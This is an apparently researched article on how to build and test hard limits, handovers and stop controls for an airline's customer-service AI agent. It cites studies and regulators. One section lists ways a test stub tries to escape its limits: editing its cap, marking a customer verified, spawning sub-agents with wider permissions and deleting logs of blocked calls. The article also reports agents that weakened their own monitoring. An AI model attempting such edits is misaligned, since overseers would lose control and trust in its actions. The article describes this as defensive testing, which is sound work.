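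Customers rated the standard chats 0.412 points lower, on a five-point scale, when the worker had the AI agent. They were not significantly more likely to come back with the same problem within a week. Ratings for the workers' other chats rose by 0.091 points, perhaps because the workers could give those chats more attention. Only 17% of all chats received a rating.

Wang and colleagues then compared the agent's chats with similar ones handled entirely by people:

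| What happened in the chat | Chats | Change in rating | Change in repeat contacts | Change in duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software found a request beyond the agent | 4,879 | −0.007 | +0.4 points | +21% |
| Software found a frustrated customer | 954 | −0.928 | +6.0 points | +50% |
| A worker stepped in first | 1,362 | −0.524 | −3.2 points | +10% |
| Nobody stepped in | 3,874 | −0.858 | −0.6 points | −48% |

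The durations here are converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates. The paper's text reports those estimates directly as percentages, so it gives 64.6% for the last row.

Transfers for technical reasons preserved quality but took longer. Those triggered by frustration went much worse. They tended to come late in the chat, after bad feeling had built up, and the workers taking over sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort when a chat seems impossible to fix, and conclude that earlier intervention is better.

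The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion, though it is plausible. Alibaba randomised the workers, not the type of transfer. For the comparisons in the table, the researchers matched chats on what was known at the start, such as the kind of problem and the tone of the first message. The frustrated group contains only customers who became frustrated later, but they were matched with customers who began the same way, most of whom may have stayed calm. A group selected for being unhappy would give lower ratings even if the transfer had no effect.

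The last row shows that ratings fell almost as much in chats where nobody stepped in, even though these customers were no more likely to return. Weighted by the number of chats, this group accounts for about two thirds of the total fall in ratings. Better transfers would not have helped customers who disliked talking to that agent, and newer agents may be more pleasant.

The airline could test when to offer a person by making the offer at the first sign of frustration in a randomly chosen half of its chats and at the second sign in the other half. It could then compare ratings and repeat contacts across all the chats in each group.

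### Triggers in code

The airline has several reasons to bring in a person, and code can detect some of them much more reliably than others:

| Trigger | What code checks | Does it need a classifier? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | A button, or the text of the message | Only for the text | Transfer at once |
| Repeated failure | The stored count reaches three | For some of the failures counted | Transfer |
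| Money at stake | Refunds on the booking would exceed $200 | No | Hold the refund for approval |
| Blocked action | The same gate has refused three calls, or a system is down | No | Transfer |
| Likely error | Measured accuracy is below the cost threshold | To identify the kind of request | Transfer |
| Early frustration | Repeated messages, or tone | Mostly | Offer a person |

A classifier is a model that assigns a label, such as "wants a person". Code responds to each label in the same way every time, but the label can be wrong, so the rows that need a classifier are not fully deterministic. A cap on steps or turns can also trigger a transfer, without a classifier.

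```
function handover_reason(chat, message):
    # facts that code can read
    if chat.pressed_person_button:    return "ASKED"
    if chat.failures >= 3:            return "NOT_UNDERSTOOD"
    if chat.same_gate_refusals >= 3:  return "BLOCKED"
    if chat.needed_system_down:       return "SYSTEM_DOWN"
    # labels from a classifier, which may be wrong
    if asks_for_person(message):      return "ASKED"
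    kind = request_type(message)
    if accuracy[kind] < 1 - 6 / error_cost[kind]:
        return "LIKELY_ERROR"
    if seems_frustrated(chat): show_person_button()
    return none
```

The refund ceiling isn't in this function because the gate already checks it. When the gate flags a refund for approval, the harness should open the request itself instead of relying on the model. The customer can stay with the agent in the meantime, since staff only have to make one decision.

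*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a working customer-service system in which a model can propose a handover, but code decides whether to make one, using stored counts of clarifying questions and requests for a person. The paper doesn't report how accurate those decisions are. One request for a person isn't always enough to trigger a handover, which may protect a small team from unnecessary transfers but can make a customer who needs help ask twice.

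### Detecting requests and frustration

Requests for a person are fairly easy to detect. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the bank NatWest that sorts fraud reports. A separate model looks for customers who want to end the chat or seem vulnerable. In tests built around set trigger phrases, over 90% of its handovers were appropriate, and it caught over 90% of the cases that needed one. It could still miss up to one request in ten, so the airline should keep the "Talk to a person" button visible throughout the chat.

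Frustration is harder to detect. At NatWest, automated and human ratings of whether a conversation would frustrate a customer agreed only about 60% of the time. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on 555 real conversations with an automated booking and reception system. The company's detector, a list of swear words and insults, never raised a false alarm but found only 1% of the frustrated users. Language models found many more but raised more false alarms.

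About a third of those conversations involved a frustrated user. If the airline's share were 5%, and the detectors made errors at the same rates, 1,000 chats would give roughly these results:

| Detector | Frustrated customers found, of 50 | Other customers flagged, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with two examples | 33 | 29 |
| GPT-4o with no examples | 48 | 162 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with no examples | 50 | 247 |

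The most sensitive detector would flag nearly 300 customers, five out of six of them wrongly. Transferring them all would overwhelm the staff, so the code above only offers a transfer to a person, and happy customers can ignore the button.

Newer models should do better than these, but any detector's measured accuracy is limited because the three people who labelled the conversations agreed only moderately with one another. They also found that frustration showed more in repetition than in angry words. Code can count repeated messages without a classifier. *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents* (2017) used the number of times a customer rephrased a request as one sign of a failing chat. But repetition can also mislead, and several detectors mistook people who kept turning down appointment times for frustrated ones. Similarly, an airline customer who rejects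 four flights may just be choosing carefully.

### What the handover note contains

A transfer without a note makes the customer start again. In *Customer Service Operations*, Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026) report that the customers they surveyed preferred a transfer in which the first agent passed on the context, even if it meant a longer wait.

Chen and colleagues had a model rate 3,149 tickets that models had written in the runs that needed outside help. It rated 74.1% as giving the recipient enough to act on. Nearly all of them fully described the fault and the help required, but 35.7% left out some of what the agent had already done or checked. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, was one of the eight models under test and rated its own tickets highest, although the tickets didn't show which model had written them.

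In customer service, the missing part can be the most expensive one. A colleague who doesn't know that the agent has already paid a refund may pay it again. Code should therefore fill in the actions from the receipts, and leave the model to summarise what the customer wants. Here is an illustrative note for the customer whose father has died:

```
REASON        Refund above $200 needs approval
CUSTOMER      Verified by login at 14:02
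BOOKING       K7Q2MX, Friday, $450, non-refundable
DONE          Looked up booking. Nothing cancelled. $0 refunded.
WAITING       Refund of $450, proposed at 14:06, not paid
UNCERTAIN     None
LAST MESSAGE  "My dad died on Tuesday and I can't travel."
SUMMARY       (model) Wants her fare back after a bereavement.
TOLD HER      "A colleague has to approve this refund."
SUGGESTION    (model) Approve as an exception.
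DEADLINE      Flight departs in 19 hours
```

The model writes only the two marked lines, and code supplies the rest. "Uncertain" is for actions such as a refund that timed out, which the colleague must check before trying again. The customer's own words appear above the summary because the summary might be wrong. "Told her" helps the colleague avoid unknowingly contradicting a promise. The full chat should be one click away.

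Wu and colleagues' system also shows staff the reply the agent tried to give and the help articles and rules behind it. This helps them spot a wrong answer, and their corrections become test cases and training data.

Kaptein and colleagues' warning about people who approve requests without looking applies to the model's suggestion, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that reviewers can come to trust automated output so much that they stop forming their own view. The airline could hide the suggestion until the colleague has read the facts, or leave it out of some notes and see whether staff decide differently.

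Somebody also has to be responsible for the customer throughout. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, transfers a task only after the recipient accepts it. For the airline, this means code keeps the conversation open until a colleague accepts it, and tries another colleague if the first doesn't.

*SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into checks, counts a reply as an escalation if it transfers the customer to a person, opens a ticket for one or says that a person will be in touch. Giving out a phone number doesn't count. The airline should count its handovers just as strictly, and it can check its own records for an accepted transfer or an open case.

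### When no person is free

Handovers work only if staff can keep up with them. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) models a chatbot that passes its unresolved requests to a person. The queue stays under control only if those requests arrive no faster, in the long run, than the person can deal with them. Customers arrive irregularly, so a real team needs some spare capacity.

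Suppose the airline has 200 chats an hour and hands over 15% of them. Staff take ten minutes on average for each one and handle one at a time. Thirty handovers an hour is enough to keep five people busy all the time. The standard formula for such queues, which assumes random arrivals and that nobody gives up, gives these illustrative waits:

| Staff on duty | Average wait | Customers who wait over three minutes |
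|---|---|---|
| 5 | Grows without limit | Eventually all |
| 6 | 6 minutes | 44% |
| 7 | 1.6 minutes | 18% |
| 8 | 33 seconds | 7% |
| 9 | 12 seconds | 2% |

With six people on duty, the queue would grow without limit if handovers rose from 15% to 18% of chats. A new model or a more sensitive frustration detector could easily cause that increase, so the airline should estimate the resulting number of handovers before changing either.

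Two agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which two systems were within 0.3 percentage points of each other in accuracy. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The second system probably needed less review because it was better at identifying the cases it would get wrong.

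A long queue also raises the cost of a handover, because each new customer adds to the waiting. Saketos and colleagues account for this by replacing *H* in the threshold with the full cost of adding one more case to the queue. Suppose six members of staff finish 36 cases an hour, ten customers are already waiting, and each minute of waiting costs the airline $0.50. A new customer would wait about 18 minutes, which adds roughly $9 to the $6 cost of the handover. The threshold falls from 90% to about 75%, so the agent would handle more of the doubtful cases itself. In their simulations, taking the queue into account made a large difference when experts were slow and none when they could keep up.

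Their model can only use the agent's answer or send the case to an expert, and it uses the answer when the queue is full. That would be reasonable for a question about baggage, but the airline can't let the agent pay a $450 refund just because its staff are busy. The airline can also save the case and act on it later. It can therefore relax the triggers for likely errors and frustration when the queue is long, but it should never relax the refund ceiling or the identity check.

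An approval request needs a time limit and a default. CHAP lets an agent ask a person a question with a fixed set of answers and a default that applies after a deadline. For a refund, the default has to be not to pay. If nobody replies in time, code can send the customer a message that the decision is still pending and keep the request open. When a colleague approves the refund, the gate should check the booking again before paying, because someone else may have already refunded it.

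If nobody can take over the conversation, code should:

- save the note as a case with a number
- ask how the customer wants to be contacted
- put cases with a deadline first, such as a flight that leaves tonight
- alert a manager if nobody picks up a case in time

The law may prevent an airline from closing its support desk overnight. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirement to maintain a live customer chat or monitored text messaging number*, covered airlines that fly to, from or within the United States must give customers free access to a live agent at all times, through at least one of a phone line, a chat option or a monitored text number. An airline can still close its chat desk at night if its phone line stays open, but the fixed message should then give the phone number instead of only promising a reply in the morning.

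Spain has gone further and set a time limit. Its new customer-service law bans answering machines and similar devices as the only form of service, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026). Customers who ask for a person by phone must get one within three minutes in at least 95% of cases. The law covers transport, and companies have until December 28, 2026 to comply, as Savko (2026) explains in *Spain bans chatbot-only support, sets a 3-minute reply rule*. If the airline's handovers were phone calls with the same arrival rate and length as in the table, it would need at least nine members of staff to meet the three-minute target.

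## Testing whether the limits hold

Any of the airline's caps, gates, fixed replies and handover rules could contain a mistake. A model that works well rarely reaches a limit, so a broken step cap can go unnoticed. The airline therefore has to deliberately trigger each limit before it lets customers use the agent.

### Replacing the model with a stub

Most of these tests work better without a real model. A stub is a few lines of code that take the model's place and return whatever the tester wants. To test the step cap, the tester uses one that always asks for another tool call:

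```
function stub_model(conversation):
    requests = requests + 1
    return tool_call(lookup, booking_id = test_bookings[requests])

result = run_agent("Where is my booking?", model = stub_model)
assert requests == 30
assert result.reason == "STEP_CAP"
assert result.reply == fixed_reply("STEP_CAP")
```

The stub keeps its own count because a test that relied on the harness's counter would miss a fault Joshi lists, in which one path through the loop skips that counter.

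The stub also has to avoid triggering other limits. If it made up booking numbers, the gate would refuse three calls and end the run. If it looked up the same booking each time, it might trigger the check for repeated calls. A tester who checked only that the run ended would then wrongly conclude that the step cap worked. This stub uses 100 real test bookings, all owned by one verified test customer, and the test checks both the number of requests and the recorded reason for stopping.

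The airline's loop has four caps, and each needs its own version of the stub:

| What the stub does | Cap under test | When the run should end |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for one lookup per reply | 30 steps | After 30 replies and 30 lookups |
| Asks for three lookups per reply | 60 tool calls | During the 21st reply, after 60 lookups |
| Reports a cost of $0.30 per reply | $2.00 | After 7 replies, at $2.10 |
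| Moves a test clock forward 20 seconds per reply | 180 seconds | After 10 replies, at 200 seconds |

In the last two rows, the run goes past its limit before it ends, because the loop checks money and time only between steps.

A stub can also show whether a setting reaches the code that should enforce it. Bernstein, a program that assigns tasks to agents, lets developers set the maximum number of turns for a task. *Explicit max_turns on task create*, a page in its documentation, suggests using this setting to cap runaway agents. Bernstein passes the number to an adapter, the code that starts a particular kind of agent, but some adapters don't accept it. In that case Bernstein logs a warning, calculates its own limit from the task's complexity, the model's speed and the timeout, and runs the task anyway.

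The page advises developers to check the adapter before relying on the setting. A developer who skipped this check and set the cap to 60 might never notice the fault, because the calculated limit could be close to 60. A test with a cap of 3 and a stub that never finishes would make the fault obvious within seconds. It would be safer for the program to refuse to start the task.

### Values on either side of a limit

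Mistakes in a comparison tend to show up at the boundary, where a programmer may have written "at least 200" instead of "more than 200". The tests for the refund ceiling should therefore include the exact limit and the nearest amounts on both sides:

| Already refunded | Proposed refund | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $199.99 | Pay |
| $0 | $200.00 | Pay |
| $0 | $200.01 | Hold for approval |
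| $120.00 | $80.00 | Pay |
| $120.00 | $80.01 | Hold for approval |
| $0 | −$300.00 | Refuse |
| $0 | "four hundred and fifty" | Refuse |
| $0 | Two refunds of $150.00 at the same moment | Pay one and hold the other |

A gate can also fail because it adds the amounts incorrectly, even if its comparison is correct. Most programming languages can't store every decimal amount exactly, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3. Whole-dollar amounts like those in the fourth row add up correctly, so the tester should also try several smaller refunds with odd cents that total exactly $200. Storing money as whole cents prevents this error.

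The test in the last row needs many repetitions, because two refunds may get past the check together only when their timing coincides. For every row, the tester should look at what the payment system actually paid, since a fault in the harness can run the tool even when the gate returns "reject". The airline also has to repeat the tests for the cancellation tool, which may refund a fare automatically.

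Counts also have boundaries to test. The airline's code transfers a chat to a person when it exceeds 25 turns, so the agent should answer the 25th message and the person should get the 26th.

### Tools that fail every time

The tester next makes one tool fail on every call and runs the stub again. The tool might return a proper error, return an error page as if it were an ordinary result, or never respond, and the harness may handle some of these failures but not others. In each case the run should end after the third failure, the customer should get the fixed reply that matches her booking, and staff should find an open case.

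A refund tool can also issue a refund and then lose its connection before confirming it. The payment system should show only one refund, however many times the harness retries.

The code that handles failures also needs testing. If the tester switches off the database behind the refund gate, no refunds should go out and someone should get an alert. If the ticket system is down, the message to the customer should leave out the case number. If the model provider is switched off, the customer should still get a reply, because code sends it.

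### Counters that start again

A cap works only if the program keeps its count for as long as the limit is meant to last. The airline should decide this for each count and then test every event that might reset it:

| Event | Steps in this turn | Failed attempts to understand | Refunds on the booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer sends another message | Start again | Keep | Keep |
| The server crashes and the run resumes | Keep | Keep | Keep |
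| The customer clears the chat | Start again | Keep | Keep |
| The agent starts a sub-agent | Share one count | Keep | Keep |

For the second row, a tester can shut down the harness after step 20 and resume the run, which should get ten more steps. For the last row, the stub can start five sub-agents that also never finish. All the stubs together should receive 30 requests. If they receive 150 or more, each sub-agent has its own counter.

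A developer could easily misread such a cap. Guild, a platform that runs agents, allows 500 model calls per "execution tree", according to its documentation, *Execution limits*. In a chat, the count restarts with each user message, so a customer who sends 25 messages could set off up to 12,500 calls. When an outside event starts the run, the limit covers the whole run.

In test runs, as in chats, Guild gives the agent a fresh allowance with each message. A scheduled job tested with several messages could therefore stay within the limit during testing but hit it in real use.

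Two of Guild's other limits also have exceptions. Its budget of 50 million tokens excludes text that the model provider has cached, so it doesn't measure everything the operator pays for. A turn that runs for more than an hour ends with a timeout, but the calling agent can resume the session with another message. Guild describes its limits as protection against runaway agents and says normal runs should never approach them. The limits may work well for that purpose, but an airline that wants a maximum per conversation has to keep its own count.

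### Agents that change their own limits

Limits don't really constrain an agent that can edit them, so the stub should test whether it can change or bypass them. It can try to change the cap in the settings file, add "limit = 1000" to a refund request, mark the customer as verified, start a sub-agent with wider permissions, and delete the record of its own blocked calls. Every attempt should fail and appear in the log, and the tester should check afterwards that no setting has changed.

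The airline's agent has only three tools, so most of these attempts should fail because no tool can carry them out. An agent with a command line can reach far more. On Guild, for example, operators can raise the one-hour timeout through an environment variable, a setting stored outside the program's code. Anyone who gives an agent a command line on such a system should check that the agent can't reach the variable.

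The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells developers to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges and to run them where they can't write to the logs. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, includes a case study on the open-source agent OpenClaw in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The case study advises trying disallowed actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring they were under.

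### Testing a rule that exists only in the prompt

The refund gate always returns the same result for the same inputs, so a few tests with refund amounts near $200 can confirm that it works. For a prompt-only rule, the airline has to run many conversations and estimate how often the rule fails, because a model's answers can vary.

Suppose the agent keeps a rule in all of 300 independent trials. If it really breaks the rule with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no breach is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

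(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So 300 perfect trials still allow a breach rate of about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer:

| Independent trials without a breach | Highest plausible breach rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If the refund rule comes up in 5,000 conversations a day, as in the earlier example, a 1% rate would mean 50 improper refunds a day. Lowering the bound to five a day takes 3,000 trials. At the illustrative price of $0.05 a step, with four steps per turn and ten turns per conversation, those trials would cost $6,000. The airline would have to pay for them again whenever it changed the model or the prompt, while the stub tests run in seconds without a model.

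A single breach in 300 trials raises the highest plausible breach rate to about 1.6%. Repeating the same script adds little evidence. If a tester runs 30 scripts ten times each without a breach, and the agent responds to each script the same way every time, the highest plausible rate is closer to 9.5% than to 1%.

The bound also applies only to conversations like the ones in the test. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that current evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in meaning and capture only part of what happens in real use. Customers who want a refund will look for wording that gets them one, so the airline needs testers who do the same.

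Some limits, such as the rule about three failed attempts, need both kinds of test. A tester can feed the counter a fixed series of labels and check that the code transfers the customer at the right message. The tester also needs a sample of real chats to measure how often the labelling model recognises a failed turn.

The airline has to run the real model on ordinary requests and count how often a limit stops legitimate work. A stub can't show this because it doesn't do any legitimate work.

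### What to record and review

Testing continues after launch, since real customers will do things that no tester thought of. Each time a limit fires, code should record which limit it was, the value that set it off, the versions of the model, prompt and rule, and what the customer read. The airline can then review four figures for each limit:

- how often it fires
- the share of false stops in a sample that a person has checked
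- how many customers get the same fixed reply more than once
- how many customers come back with the same problem within a week

Separate figures for each gate matter because one gate can be right every time while another blocks mostly legitimate requests, as happened in the airline benchmark. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends prioritizing reviews of cases where a guardrail fired or a person refused an action.

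Reviewers should also read some conversations in which no limit fired, since a missed breach leaves no record of a stop. A limit that never fires also needs attention, because customers may never reach it or an update may have disconnected it. The airline can find out which by having a program request a $200.01 refund on a test booking every morning.

IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that sells software for automating office work, reviews its own IT support agent. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles the safest 60% of tickets without an engineer, such as password resets, and every two weeks a reviewer audits a selection of them. An engineer has to approve the agent's fix for another 30%, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%. The case study reports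 a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees, but not how many mistakes the audits found.

### One month at the airline

Suppose the airline tries its agent on 10,000 conversations in a month. It raises the step cap from 30 to 50 for a random half of them. The figures are illustrative.

| Limit | Times it fired | Cases checked | False stops among them | Estimated false stops in the month | Customers back within a week |
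|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check, after three refusals | 90 | 45 | 18 | 36 | 30% |
| Refund ceiling | 240 | 60 | 0 | 0 to 12 | 8% |
| Three failed attempts to understand | 500 | 100 | 8 | 40 | 12% |
| 30-step cap, in half the chats | 300 | 300 | 30 | 30 | 11% |
| 25-turn cap | 150 | 50 | 30 | 90 | 28% |

Across all conversations, 9% of customers came back within a week.

A high share of the identity check's stops are false, and most of these involve customers who had lost access to their email. Loosening the check would also help strangers get into other people's bookings, so a better solution is to let staff verify these customers by phone.

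The refund ceiling had no false stops in the sample, but with only 60 cases the true rate could still be about 5%. Staff approved 200 of the 240 refunds it held, which isn't in itself a reason to raise the ceiling, because its purpose was to have a person decide. The approvals may also mean little if staff weren't reading the requests. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers override the system and how quickly they respond. If half of these approvals took less than ten seconds, the airline should look at how its staff review refunds before it changes the ceiling.

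The eight false stops after three failed attempts came from wrong labels, so the airline should improve the labelling model and keep the limit at three.

Logs and replays of stopped runs end at the cap, so the evidence on the 30-step cap comes from the half of the chats with a higher cap. Of the 300 runs there that passed step 30, 30 (10%) succeeded by step 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 14%. By the earlier calculation, raising the cap would be worthwhile only if at least 17% succeeded, so it should stay at 30.

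The 25-turn cap was originally a guess. In 30 of the 50 chats the reviewers read, the agent was making progress when the cap ended the conversation, often while helping a family change several tickets. Raising the cap to 35 turns would add up to ten turns of four steps each, which would cost up to $2 per chat, or $300 for all 150. If the same share of the 150 chats, or 90, then finished without a handover, the airline would save $540 at $6 per handover.

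The $240 gain isn't certain. The share of chats making progress could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%, and some of those chats wouldn't finish by turn 35. Models also tend to follow written rules less well late in a conversation. If a wrong fare quote costs $60, four extra ones would cancel the gain. But the refund ceiling and identity check would still apply, so the airline can safely try the higher cap in a random half of its chats and have reviewers check the fare quotes after turn 25.

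The log of fixed replies shows that 35 customers got the same fixed reply in two separate chats, and 24 of them were asking about travelling with a pet. The agent has no tool for pet travel requests, so it would fail at them under any limit. Until the airline builds one, code should send those requests straight to a person.

### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote its guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends that agents stop and pass uncertain cases to a person by default, and that operators set constraints the agents can't override and limit resource use to interrupt long-running tasks. Designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. The airline's refund gate follows this advice.

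The same document also recommends using measures that depend on models alongside hard constraints, such as clear "do-not-do" rules and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. An operator who uses these model-dependent measures needs the sampling tests as well as the boundary tests.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says organisations should settle before deployment who owns an agent, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. On August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, the NCSC issued further advice to apply until it publishes formal guidance. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that this interim advice told organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework,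 and to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its access to the network and the model.

CIR Magazine's *NCSC* quotes the agency on being able to "pull the plug" on an agent. The airline can practise this with 100 stub runs in progress. A member of staff presses the emergency stop, and the tester measures how long tool calls keep reaching the booking system. The drill should also check what customers see and whether the stop works when the harness has frozen. Withdrawing the agent's access to the booking system would cover that case.

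NIST, the US standards agency, gives more general guidance in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023). It asks organisations to have ways to deactivate AI systems that don't behave as intended, and to make someone responsible for doing so.

Singapore's framework comes closest to distinguishing limits in code from limits in prompts. In the OpenClaw case study, IMDA advises enforcing human approval through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt. The framework also recommends rolling agents out gradually and monitoring them continuously. The current version, 1.5, dates from May 20, 2026, and was updated on June 5.

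The EU's AI Act will make some of this a legal duty, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to override or reverse its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The measures must fit the system's risks and autonomy. An agent that changes bookings and pays small refunds is probably not high-risk, but one that screened the airline's job applicants would be.

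These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.

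Article 14 also requires the system to halt "in a safe state". A switch that only ends the program may not achieve this if someone presses it between a cancellation and its refund. A tester can press the switch at each stage of a cancellation and check that code then pays the approved refund, restores the booking or passes the case to a person.
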